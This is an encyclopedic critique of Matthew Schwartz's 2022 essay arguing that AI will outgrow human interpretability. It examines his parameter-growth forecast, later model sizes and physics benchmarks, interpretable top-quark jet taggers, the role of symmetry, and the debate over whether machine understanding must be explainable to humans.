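# Matthew D. Schwartz's essay "Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?" (2022)

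## The essay and its forecast that machines will outgrow human understanding

*Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* is a two-page comment by the physicist Matthew D. Schwartz. *Nature Reviews Physics* published it online on 2 November 2022 and printed it in its December issue (volume 4, pages 741–742). Schwartz argues that people will understand less and less of how artificial intelligence (AI) reaches its scientific results, and that scientists should accept this.

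Schwartz is a physics professor at Harvard who works on quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics. He wrote a best-selling textbook on it, *Quantum Field Theory and the Standard Model*. He also researches machine learning and helps lead IAIFI, the US National Science Foundation's institute for AI and fundamental physics, according to the Aspen Center for Physics' profile *Matthew Schwartz*.

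The AI systems in question are neural networks, which turn an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are called parameters. Training changes them little by little to improve the outputs, so nobody sets them by hand. A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text.

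Interpretability here means the degree to which a human can understand how a model arrives at its output. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that some researchers used the word to mean knowledge of a model's inner workings, while others meant any useful explanation of its answers after the fact.

The title of Schwartz's essay covers three questions that are worth keeping apart:

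- Can a person understand the model, meaning how it gets from input to output? This is interpretability.
- Can a person understand the result, meaning why the finding is true?
- Can a person verify the result, by experiment, repeated calculation or a proof checker?

Understanding how an AI works is different from understanding its results. Suppose a network proposes a formula for how a material conducts heat. A physicist might derive the formula from known laws, and so understand it completely, without knowing how the network found it. Or the formula might agree with every measurement while nobody can explain why it holds. Schwartz moves between the two kinds of understanding without saying so. He begins with the model, describing scientists who distrust correct predictions until someone explains the AI's success. By the end he is discussing the results, and compares humans to cats that cannot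 learn calculus.

### The argument in steps

Schwartz does not number his steps, but the essay has roughly this structure:

1. Machines are outgrowing brains. Neural networks grow millions of times faster than brains evolved, and will soon pass the human level and keep going.
2. A machine's advantage does not reduce to human concepts. Researchers can extract a few familiar ideas from a successful network, but the network always does better than those ideas alone. His example is a network that identifies top quarks.
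3. A mind can understand something that it cannot explain to a lesser mind. This is his reply to Mario Krenn and co-authors, who had argued in the same issue that a machine with real understanding should be able to pass it on to a human.

From these he draws two conclusions: that interpretability is becoming unattainable, and that it is unnecessary.

Interpretability could be unattainable and still necessary, just as a patient may need a drug that nobody can make. If scientists needed to understand their models and could not, it might be sensible not to use those models for certain jobs. To show that interpretability is unnecessary, Schwartz needs a further premise, something like "verification is enough for science". He hints at this when he complains about people who withhold trust "even when AI makes testably correct predictions", but he does not defend it at any length. He mostly offers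 a comparison with earlier blows to human pride, such as the discoveries that the Earth is not at the centre of the Solar System and is far older than six thousand years. Those cases show that people can get used to being less important, but not that science works just as well when nobody understands its instruments.

### The growth comparison

Schwartz begins his argument about growth with a 1979 article by the physicist Freeman Dyson on the far future of life. As Schwartz reports it, Dyson estimated that a new species takes about 10⁶ years to evolve, a genus 10⁸, and the whole path from primaeval slime to *Homo sapiens* less than 10¹⁰. Schwartz extrapolates that after 10¹¹ years biologists would need a category above kingdom, and after 10²⁰ the difference between humans and protozoa would be negligible. On this view, humans are an early stage in a long evolution, and nothing suggests that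 their way of understanding is the final one.

Schwartz places machines on the same scale as animals by comparing a neural network's parameters with a brain's synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A human brain has around 100 trillion synapses, a cat's around 10 trillion and a honeybee's around 1 billion. PaLM, the large language model that Google described in April 2022, had 540 billion parameters, which puts it between the bee and the cat. Similar models had 100 million parameters "just a few years ago", so Schwartz estimates, crudely by his own account, that models grow about tenfold per year. By contrast, the brain in the human lineage took 10 million years to triple in size.

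Dividing the human synapse count by PaLM's parameter count gives 10¹⁴ / (5.4 × 10¹¹), or about 185. At tenfold growth per year, language models would close that gap in log₁₀(185) ≈ 2.3 years, around the middle of 2024. By 2030 they would have several hundred thousand times as many parameters as a human has synapses. Schwartz wrote only that language models would reach *Homo sapiens* "within a few years" and move beyond us by the end of the decade.

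The exponents of the two growth rates differ by a factor of about 20 million, not the million that Schwartz states. Tenfold growth a year is one power of ten per year, while a tripling over 10 million years is log₁₀(3)/10⁷, or about 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ powers of ten per year. The error understates his case, and nothing else in the essay depends on it.

Tenfold growth a year was also a fair description of the recent past, but Schwartz was extending a burst that had lasted only about four years. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, found that language models grew by five orders of magnitude between 2018 and 2022, which is faster than tenfold a year. From 1950 to 2018, the models had grown by seven orders of magnitude, or under 30% a year.

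The essay's single figure plots both histories, measured in numbers of synapses and parameters, on a logarithmic scale and draws a straight line through each. In the caption, Schwartz predicts that "any hope of interpreting and understanding AI will exponentially fade," but the figure includes no measure of how well anyone understood the networks at each size.

As evidence beyond size, Schwartz cites Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google trained further on scientific web pages and their mathematical notation. Minerva answered high-school and college-level science questions and showed its work in text and equations. He admits one might object that it was only generalizing from memorized examples, but asks whether human students do anything so different. He also concedes that PaLM learned inefficiently. Training it took about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and 1 million kilowatt-hours, while he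 estimates that a human uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours over the 16 years needed to learn to solve the same problems. He expects efficiency to improve.

### Golubeva's objections

Golubeva, an AI researcher who knew Schwartz through IAIFI, published a rebuttal, *On interpretability in AI*, on 20 November 2022. She first wrote it in the institute's internal chat. She mostly argues that scientists need interpretability, but two of her objections concern the growth comparison.

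Parameters are not synapses. Artificial neurons resemble biological ones only loosely, and Golubeva recalled at least one paper that equated a single synapse with a whole multi-layer network. She did not know whether neuroscientists agreed. If they do, we can learn little about how a network compares with a brain by counting each parameter as one synapse.

How serious this objection is depends on what replaces the one-to-one count. If one synapse were equivalent to 1,000 parameters, the crossing point would come three years later at Schwartz's rate, but his conclusion would survive, because a fixed ratio only delays the crossing when growth is exponential. The objection is much more serious if no such ratio exists, so that two systems with equal counts can differ enormously in what they can do.

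Golubeva's other objection is about data. Schwartz assumes that networks become more capable as they get larger, but what a network learns also depends on the amount, quality and form of its data. Golubeva says he mentions the shortage of advanced scientific text without resolving it. That is a little unfair, since he does suggest that machines could generate their own training data, as the Go program AlphaGo did. But this was only a suggestion, and the evidence available in 2022 supported her. Minerva's score of about 50% was a record for language models but poor for a well-prepared human. Galactica, a Meta model meant to produce academic papers from short prompts, had just failed publicly within days of its release.

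### What happened to model size

The tenfold trend ended almost at once. Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, so the evidence is partly indirect. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters in March 2023. That was ten times the size of GPT-3, but the increase had taken almost three years. The leading models then shrank. Erdil used their prices and text-generation speeds to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, and warned that the GPT-4o figure could easily be off by a factor of two. If he is right, both were smaller than PaLM.

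Erdil gives several reasons why models shrank. After ChatGPT, companies were serving so many users that the cost of running a model began to matter as much as the cost of training it, and small models are cheaper to run. New research showed that earlier models had been too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Developers also learned to train small models on the output of large ones, and to let a model write out long reasoning before it answers, which is cheaper with a small model. Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking, and they did not. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it called the largest model with publicly downloadable parameters. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, Reuters reported in *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026). The previous record holder, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had 1.6 trillion, according to Caixin's *Kimi发2.8万亿参数模型K3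 称是最大开源模型* (2026).

Bojie Li of the company Pine AI estimated the size of closed models by testing how many facts they can recall and comparing their scores with those of 89 open models of known size. Li's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is about 9.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. Alan D. Thompson reproduces the estimate on his site LifeArchitect.ai.

| Date | Model | Parameters | At tenfold a year from PaLM |
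|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | PaLM | 540 billion | 540 billion |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion (estimate) | 4.5 trillion |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 400 billion (estimate) | 79 trillion |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion (estimate) | 5,400 trillion |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 9,600 trillion |

Kimi K3, released more than four years after PaLM, is about five times its size, and the human brain still has 36 times as many synapses as Kimi K3 has parameters. Schwartz nevertheless repeated the tenfold figure in a talk in March 2026. The brain analogy is also still in use. Zhang (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI releases 'world's largest open-source model' Kimi K3* that a Moonshot representative compared parameters to neural connections when presenting the model.

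Models may still reach the human count within Schwartz's deadline. In a forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov estimates from the memory of planned computer hardware that the largest models will grow from about 10 trillion parameters in 2026 to 240 trillion in 2028. The estimate rests on many assumptions, and Nesov expects the 2028 models to be short of training text by a factor of about four and a half, which is Golubeva's problem again. The comparison with the human brain also depends on which parameters are counted, because Nesov's 2028 model would use only 7.9 trillion of them for any given word. It would be well above the brain in total parameters but well below it in parameters used per word.

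### What happened to ability

AI progress sped up after 2023, although it should have slowed if parameter count were what mattered. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index, and its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, while models were shrinking. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. A later Epoch AI report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and also attributed it to reasoning models.

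Anthropic's figures fit this. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published its record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further on specific skills. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress, or better training methods, has been the main source of growth in ability in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. That is less than a hundred times the figure Schwartz gave for PaLM. Kaplan adds that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments and synthetic data use so much of it.

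"Most" allows exceptions, and Nesov pointed out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the largest Claude models may have used more. But some of Kaplan's comparisons do not depend on total computing power. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. The gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for succeeding at tasks.

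Physics offers a more direct test of what Schwartz expected. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) posed 57 new problems in high-energy theory and cosmology, from undergraduate to research level, and the best models early that year left most of the research-level ones unsolved.

In October 2026, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues reported a very different result in *TheoPhysEval*. They collected 50 unpublished research-level problems from specialists across theoretical physics, who were asked for problems whose answers were easy to verify but hard to guess. A world expert would typically need a day or less for a problem in their own specialty, and people in neighbouring specialties considerably longer. One problem was to adapt a black hole calculation from an earlier paper on five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions. The solver had to find the paper, modify its equations, and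 solve them numerically near points where they are ill-behaved. Each AI agent worked without human hints and could write and run its own programs. Graders compared its final answer, usually a number, with the expert's.

The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra running in its coding tool Codex, solved 49 of the 50 problems for an average of under $3 each. It still solved 46 without web search, which suggests it had memorized large parts of the physics literature. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46 with or without it. Weaker models made mistakes that an expert would catch, such as using the five-dimensional formulas unchanged in the black-hole problem. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once per track, so small differences in these scores mean little, but the jump since early 2025 is far too large to be explained by variation between runs.

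This shows superhuman breadth and at least expert-level calculation, but physics involves more than that. Chandra and colleagues describe their problems as "turn-the-crank" research, where known techniques extend a known result. They note that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, but that autonomous agents had not yet produced a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. In their experience, agents are weak at choosing interesting questions and at changing direction when a problem is too hard. On another benchmark, *OpenProblemBench* (2026), which has 82 unsolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, GPT-6 Astra had the best solve rate of seven configurations, at 14%, as judged by four AI models.

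Schwartz's forecast was much better than the comparison of parameter counts with human synapse counts behind it. He expected machines to go from a passable grasp of college science to the human level within a few years, and for calculation in theoretical physics they roughly did, using models that still have far fewer parameters than a human has synapses on nearly any estimate. Golubeva was right that parameter counts would not predict ability, but anyone who took her objections as a reason to expect slow progress would have made a less accurate forecast than Schwartz.

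### Does greater ability make a machine incomprehensible?

The growth premise is supposed to support the conclusion that interpretability is unattainable. It does so only if machines that surpass us are harder to understand because of their greater ability.

Human-level ability doesn't seem to be an important threshold for whether people can understand a model. Lipton describes a strict standard on which a person understands a model only if they can step through every calculation in a reasonable time. A network of 100 million parameters fails that test, though such networks were nowhere near human ability. Relative size is probably also the wrong thing for Schwartz to look at, since humans have about 100,000 times as many synapses as a honeybee and biologists still cannot fully explain how a honeybee's brain works. Lipton also remarks that humans are not transparent in any of the senses he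 describes. Physicists still accept one another's results without knowing what happened in their colleagues' brains.

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers as wrong. When they consulted the experts who had written the problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the corrected solutions agreed with Astra's answers. Astra had outperformed the experts on these problems, and the experts understood more afterwards than they had before. This is only weak evidence about the future, because the test admitted only problems that experts had already solved and could verify, which ruled out any result that no human could follow.

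Machines might get better at explaining as their other abilities improve. Whether they do depends on where their extra ability comes from. If they are only doing familiar steps faster and with fewer mistakes, people can follow the result afterwards, even if they could not have produced it. But Schwartz thinks the machines have "a qualitatively different way of understanding data", which no parameter count could establish. His evidence is the network that identifies top quarks.

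## Whether a machine's advantage can be reduced to human concepts: the top-quark example

The top quark is the heaviest known elementary particle. It decays almost at once, nearly always into a bottom quark and a W boson, and the W boson often decays into two lighter quarks. Each of these quarks turns into a narrow spray of particles, called a jet, before it reaches a detector. When the top quark moves fast enough, the three jets merge into one wide jet with three dense cores, or prongs. Light quarks and gluons also produce jets, usually with a single prong, and at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) they do so far more often than top quarks. Top tagging is the task of picking out the top-quark jets.

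The traditional way is to compute observables, quantities that physicists define and calculate from collision data, such as the mass of a jet. Many are designed to detect signs of the W boson. In *Feature Selection with Distance Correlation*, Das, Kasieczka and Shih (2022) use a very simple version. They divide the jet into exactly three smaller ones, compute the combined mass of each pair, and keep the pair whose mass is closest to the W boson's. In a top jet, that pair's mass is usually near the right value, about 80 GeV. Schwartz co-developed a human-designed method of this kind, "Top Tagging", and lists it in *Modern Machine Learning and Particle Physics* (2021), the review he cites for the example.

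A neural network can instead work from the particles themselves. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) uses benchmark data in which each jet is a list of up to 200 particles, with the energy and three momentum components of each. The network trains on simulated jets because a simulation records which ones came from top quarks. No one programs in the mass of the W boson or the fact that the particle exists.

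### How large the margin is

Two numbers describe a tagger's performance. Signal efficiency is the share of top jets it keeps. Background rejection is the total number of ordinary jets divided by the number it wrongly keeps, so a rejection of 100 means that one ordinary jet in 100 gets through.

For *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector* (2024), the ATLAS Collaboration, which runs one of the large LHC experiments, trained six taggers on about 9 million simulated jets. One took 15 human-designed observables as input and had a background rejection of 47 at 50% efficiency. ParticleNet, the best of the others, took the particles as input and had a rejection of 156 at the same efficiency.

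Suppose a sample holds 1,000 top jets and a million ordinary ones. Both taggers keep 500 top jets. The tagger that uses the observables also keeps about 21,200 ordinary jets, while ParticleNet keeps about 6,400. Top jets then make up 2.3% of the jets kept by the observable-based tagger and 7.2% of those kept by ParticleNet.

The tagger that uses the observables is also a neural network, and only its inputs are human concepts. Clumsy human rules for combining the observables therefore cannot explain the gap. But two of the five networks that worked from the particles, or from an image made of them, did worse than this tagger, with rejections of 18 and 24, so access to all the data is not enough by itself to outperform it.

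### The methods that "miss the point"

Schwartz names three ways of finding out what such a network has learned:

- **Exploring the latent space**, meaning the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. In *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), researchers did this with networks trained on data about atomic nuclei. They found a helix in these numbers and extracted concepts from it that resemble the main ones in human nuclear theory.
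- **Fitting the output to formulas**, or symbolic regression. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025) describes a program that breeds a population of candidate formulas, trading accuracy against simplicity, until a short one approximates the network.
- **Shapley values**, which come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a payoff among the players. For a model, they credit each input with its average effect on the output across the possible combinations of other inputs. The preprint *Interpretable machine learning in Physics* (2022) uses them both to explain single predictions and to rank variables overall.

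The preprint became *Lessons on interpretable machine learning from particle physics* (Grojean, Paul and colleagues, 2022), the comment that Schwartz cites for these methods. Its argument conflicts with his, however, because Grojean, Paul and colleagues hold that without interpretability nothing guarantees that an algorithm's outcome is correct or robust.

Schwartz grants that the methods may extract a handful of simple observables, but says that "the machine always does better than these observables alone". In his view, this margin is the key to the machine's power and will only grow.

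The claim could mean that a handful of familiar observables performs worse than the network or, more strongly, that no set of observables humans can define will match it. Schwartz needs the stronger reading, because otherwise physicists could catch up by inventing better observables.

Taken literally, the strong reading is false because the network's output is itself a quantity computed from the particles, and anyone can write down the arithmetic. The reading is interesting only if the observables must be few and simple enough to understand.

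### Replacing the network with observables

Physicists have many candidates, called energy flow polynomials. Each one multiplies the energy shares of several particles by powers of the angles between them, then sums the result over every choice of particles in the jet. One of the simplest is Σ_a Σ_b z_a z_b θ_ab, where z_a is particle a's share of the jet's momentum and θ_ab is the angle between particles a and b. It is large when the energy is spread widely.

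Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2020), in *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, searched 7,545 of these polynomials for what a network had learned. The task was to identify jets from W bosons, which are easier to analyse than top jets because they have two prongs. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a tagger scores a random signal jet above a random background jet. A small network that combined six well-known observables reached 0.9504, and a network that read jet images reached 0.9531.

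To find what the six observables missed, they took pairs of one signal jet and one background jet and kept only the pairs that the network and the observables ranked differently. They then searched for the polynomial that agreed best with the network on those pairs. Adding it as a seventh observable raised the AUC to 0.9528, which matches the network's within the uncertainty. The new observable involves four particles at a time and gives extra weight to the energetic ones. Earlier work on jets had overlooked this kind of quantity.

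This result, published two years before Schwartz's essay, contradicts his "always". It also shows that physicists can learn new concepts by studying a network, whereas Schwartz writes as if they could only translate it into concepts they already have. The seven observables matched the network's overall performance but still ranked about 3% of pairs differently, which Faucett and colleagues take as a sign that the observables miss some information. Any two separately trained classifiers normally disagree somewhat, so the 3% does not necessarily reflect a concept that humans lack. A more serious limitation is that the network's performance was not the best achievable, since Das and colleagues later exceeded its AUC by choosing polynomials in a different way.

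Top jets are harder. Das and colleagues started with the jet's mass, its momentum and the mass of the W candidate, and added polynomials one at a time from a pool of 7,320. At each step they took the jets that their current tagger classified with the least certainty and chose the polynomial that, together with those already selected, was most strongly related to the correct label. At 30% efficiency, the first polynomial gave a background rejection of 287, the third brought it to 894, and after nine it levelled off at about 1,250. The search picked the same first six polynomials in all five repetitions. Five of those six respond to three-pronged structure, as expected for a top quark.

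The resulting tagger had only 1,440 parameters and equalled a reduced version of ParticleNet. Out of a million ordinary jets, the twelve observables let through 800, while the best networks of the time let through about 440, or one in every 2,200 to 2,300. Whether this margin is "key" to the network's power depends on how one measures it. The observables already remove 99.92% of the background, and the network removes 99.96%. But the network nearly halves the background that remains, which matters a great deal to a physicist looking for a rare signal.

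Das and colleagues found that choosing polynomials by their Shapley values was only marginally better than choosing at random. Schwartz might have predicted this poor result, but the reason for it is mundane. Computing Shapley values exactly is impractical beyond about ten inputs, and the usual approximations assume that the inputs are independent, whereas the thousands of polynomials here overlap.

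The weak reading therefore holds for top tagging, but the strong one remains open. Das and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap may exist because their search missed the best combination, or because the 7,320 polynomials don't capture all the relevant physics. In the second case, there could be useful observables that nobody has invented yet. The team hopes to match the best networks with a handful of these, but no one has shown that this is possible.

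### Does the network use the W boson?

Rai and Ganguly (2026) studied this question in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* by examining the components of a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, which they trained on top jets. Its 16 attention heads control how information about one particle affects the processing of another. Six of the heads were enough to recover 97.3% of the AUC.

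Rai and Ganguly also tested which observables a simple linear formula could predict from the network's internal numbers. The formula explained up to 94.5% of the variation in an observable designed for two-pronged jets, but at most 80.4% for those designed for three-pronged jets, even though a top jet has three prongs. They suggest that the network had learned the easier task of finding the W boson's two-pronged decay. Physicists had been doing the same thing by hand, which counts against Schwartz's view that the machine understands data differently. The evidence is mixed, however, because four of the six heads distinguished top jets more by three-particle patterns than by two-particle ones.

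The 97.3% is also less impressive than it sounds. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and among good taggers a difference in AUC of about 0.001 can correspond to a 40% difference in background rejection. The six heads' AUC falls short of the full network's by more than twenty times that 0.001. Rai and Ganguly have explained much of what the network does, but the margin Schwartz cares about could easily be in the part they haven't explained.

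### Will the gap keep growing?

*Virtues and Vices of Equivariant Transformers* (Favaro, Plehn and colleagues, 2026) collects newer results on the benchmark that Das and colleagues used. The table lists some of them alongside the twelve observables.

| Tagger | Training jets | Lorentz symmetry built in | Background rejection at 30% efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve observables | 1.2 million | not applicable | 1,249 |
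| Plain transformer | 1.2 million | no | 1,613 |
| L-GATr-slim | 1.2 million | yes | 2,264 |
| L-GATr-slim, larger and pretrained | 100 million | yes | 3,062 |
| OmniLearned-L, pretrained | 1,058 million | no | 3,486 |

The gap has grown since 2022, as Schwartz predicted, but all of the growth came from networks first trained on other, much larger collections of jets. Among networks trained without this extra data, the best in the table is no better than the best of 2022. The observables were not developed with the extra data either, so the comparison favors the networks that were trained on it.

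The gap can't grow forever on a fixed task, because there is a best possible tagger. It ranks each jet by the probability of getting that jet from a top quark divided by the probability of getting it from an ordinary particle. Nobody can compute this ratio for the usual simulated jets. In *The Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, Geuskens, Gite and colleagues (2024) instead trained a generative model that builds jets particle by particle, much as a language model builds sentences, and assigns each jet an exact probability. When set to keep half of the artificial top-quark jets, the best taggers wrongly accepted about one in 550 ordinary jets, while the optimal tagger would accept one in 3,300. If real jets are similar, even the best networks accept about six times as many ordinary jets as the optimal tagger would.

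Pang, Faroughy and colleagues (2025), in *SURFing to the Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, think the large gap is an artefact. Using a different generative model, they found that the optimum was within a factor of two of a leading tagger's performance. They then trained a model of the first type on jets from the second, for which they knew the true optimum. This new model made top jets look far easier to separate than they were. The result is good evidence against the 3,300 figure, but it doesn't establish the real limit, because a classifier could partly tell the second model's jets from the originals, and that model may have smoothed away real differences. Koller and Reyes-González (2026), in *The fundamental limit of jet tagging*, used the original method and found much smaller gaps for W, Z and Higgs jets, but declined to give a definitive limit.

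If Pang and colleagues are right, networks have little room left to outperform the observables in top tagging. The ever-growing gap Schwartz predicts would then have to appear on other problems.

### Learning the simulator

A network trained on simulated jets may learn the simulator's flaws along with the physics. Part of its advantage over human-designed observables could then come from recognising those flaws, and that part would be unlikely to correspond to any physical concept.

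The ATLAS Collaboration tested how sensitive its taggers were to such flaws by altering the simulated measurements within the detector's known errors and swapping in other models of how quarks turn into sprays of particles. The most powerful taggers had the largest uncertainties. In an earlier test, described in *A generic anti-QCD jet tagger* (2017), physicists trained taggers on jets from two simulation programs, Pythia and Herwig, and tried each tagger on both. The choice of training program mostly made little difference, but for one hypothetical kind of particle, the Pythia-trained tagger did significantly worse on Herwig jets than the Herwig-trained tagger did.

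Some of the margin is real, since LHC experiments have used particle-level taggers to make several analyses more sensitive. To do so, physicists measure how often a tagger succeeds on real collisions and correct for the difference from simulation, which they have done for only a few such taggers. Checking is easier with observables, because physicists can compare a dozen distributions with real data one by one. Thaler (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Particle Physics*, accordingly treats interpretability as part of estimating a measurement's uncertainties.

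Schwartz's statement that the network trains "without any insight from the standard model", the established theory of particle physics, also needs qualifying, because people used that theory to write the simulator. The network may find consequences of the theory that people had missed, but this example cannot show a machine grasping laws of nature that humans don't know.

### Symmetry

Schwartz expects symmetry to matter less to machines than to physicists. He regards symmetry mainly as an aid to human thought, like good notation, and points out that electromagnetic fields behave the same whether or not anyone knows about relativity. He argues that since a machine's internal notation need not resemble Feynman diagrams, symmetries probably need not matter as much to it either.

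Notation and symmetry help in different ways, however, because a symmetry restricts what a theory can predict, while a change of notation doesn't affect the predictions. A learner that doesn't know the restriction has to work it out from data.

Jet tagging offers a test because physicists can build Lorentz symmetry into a network. This symmetry of relativity means that the laws of physics are the same for observers moving at different constant velocities. In the table above, the plain transformer and the first L-GATr-slim have about 2 million parameters each and trained on the same jets, but L-GATr-slim, which includes the symmetry, has a 40% higher background rejection. The advantage remains with more data. On a collection of 100 million jets, *Economical Jet Taggers* (2025) reports a rejection of 24,390 for a plain transformer and 47,619 for the full L-GATr, at 50% efficiency for top jets.

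The symmetry has to suit the task. The collider's beam and detector single out particular directions, so Lorentz symmetry doesn't hold exactly for the recorded jets. *Lorentz Local Canonicalization* (2025) reports that a network that couldn't break the symmetry did only marginally better than one that didn't use it. Favaro and colleagues found that using the symmetry gave almost no benefit in identifying jets from bottom and charm quarks, where the useful information is mostly in the particles' tracks.

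Ordinary networks don't seem to learn the symmetry on their own. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *What Do Lorentz-Equivariant Jet Taggers Learn?*, applied random Lorentz transformations to 200 jets and measured how much each tagger's raw score changed. The average change was about 0.5% for L-GATr, which is Lorentz-equivariant, and 120% for a plain transformer. The difference is very large, even though relative changes can exaggerate it when a score is near zero.

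Schwartz was right that a network can succeed without a symmetry that physicists prize. But networks that have it usually do better, which suggests that symmetry is more than a convenience for human minds. Very large amounts of data can make up for its absence. OmniLearned-L, a much larger network trained on ten times as many jets, beats the pretrained L-GATr-slim at 30% efficiency and equals it at 50%. Schwartz also suggests that machines may have concepts more powerful than symmetry that humans could never understand. These experiments cannot test that, because people chose symmetry and built it into the networks.

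## Whether understanding must be explainable to humans

Schwartz's suggestion that some concepts may always be beyond humans was a reply to an article in the same issue of *Nature Reviews Physics*. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction. They think scientists would still not be satisfied without knowing how the oracle arrived at its predictions.

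### What Krenn and colleagues proposed

They reviewed the literature, collected dozens of accounts from working scientists, and described three roles that AI can play:

- **Computational microscope.** The machine supplies data that experiments cannot yet provide. Simulations of the coronavirus's spike protein, for example, revealed new functions of the sugars attached to it.
- **Resource of inspiration.** The machine produces a surprise, and people work out the reason for it. One program that searched for quantum optics experiments found a setup with far more entanglement than expected. Physicists found the principle behind it and could then apply it without a computer.
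- **Agent of understanding.** The machine gains new understanding by itself. Krenn and colleagues knew of no example.

Their definition of understanding comes from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. Scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it, and a theory is intelligible if they can recognize its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. For example, a physicist who knows that heat makes gas molecules move faster can see, without solving an equation, that heating a sealed container of gas will raise the pressure inside.

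From this, Krenn and colleagues derive two conditions, either of which is enough to show that a machine understands. The first is that it can recognize a theory's consequences in this way and use them in a new context. The second, the transfer criterion, is that it can pass its understanding on to a human expert. They also propose a test in which a machine teaches a theory to a human student, and a human referee then questions the two separately. If the referee cannot tell the quality of their explanations apart, the machine has understood the theory.

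The first condition doesn't mention humans, and each condition is only sufficient for understanding, so a machine that fails to explain itself might still understand. But Krenn and colleagues also say that a machine that truly understands something will be able to explain it, even if it is far beyond what experts know today. Schwartz disputes this claim, which they state as a belief with little argument.

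The transfer criterion could also produce false positives, since a textbook gives people understanding without having any. The referee's questions to the machine partly guard against this. *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) leaves open whether an AI must itself understand something to bring new understanding to humans.

### The child, the lion, the bat and the cat

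Schwartz likens the transfer criterion to a saying often attributed to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, that you don't understand a concept unless you can explain it to a child. He objects that a Nobel laureate and a child have the same cognitive capacity on evolutionary timescales. We therefore learn little about explaining something to a different kind of mind by explaining it to a child.

That is a fair point, although Krenn and colleagues asked for a human expert, not a child. A child may also need twenty years of education to understand the laureate's work, so physicists who can't understand a machine's result after a month might still understand it later.

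Schwartz then turns to minds that differ more, quoting Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we would not understand him. On the usual reading, Wittgenstein meant that words get their meaning from shared activities and ways of living, and that we share too few of these with lions. This argument applies poorly to language models, because they learn from human writing and people use them for human purposes. It applies better to the top-quark network, although that network doesn't produce language.

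The bat example comes from Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay *What is it like to be a bat?* Nagel argued that we can't learn what it feels like to perceive the world by sonar, however much we know about a bat's brain. His argument was about subjective experience, and biologists understand a good deal about how sonar works without knowing how it feels. Similarly, we might never know what it is like to be a machine, if it is like anything, and still understand the physics it does.

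The cat that cannot learn calculus is the only example that bears directly on whether some physics might be beyond us, because the cat lacks the cognitive capacity and no amount of teaching would help. There is no reason to assume that evolution gave humans a brain that can understand everything. But the example doesn't show where human limits are, or whether any machine has passed them.

Humans also have language, writing, mathematics and instruments, so the limits of their understanding may not be fixed as a cat's are. Teenagers now learn calculus with much the same brains that people had in the Stone Age. People can also split a long argument into small steps, write them down and check each one, so perhaps a patient person with enough paper could follow any argument.

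A person can follow every step of a calculation without understanding the theory behind it. Someone could check a billion lines of algebra and still have to redo the calculation to find out what would happen if one assumption changed. By de Regt and Dieks's definition, that person doesn't understand the theory. Humans avoid this problem by packing many steps into a single concept, and Schwartz says that physicists break their models into manageable blocks. But some true theories may have no version short enough for a human to keep in mind. Whether machines will discover many of these is an empirical question that comparisons with animals can't settle.

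### "Because we build these machines"

Schwartz asks why we should expect machines to be able to explain things to us. Golubeva answers that machines are tools we build, and engineers can design them to communicate. She adds that AI doesn't evolve independently, so evolutionary comparisons between AI and animal cognition don't apply.

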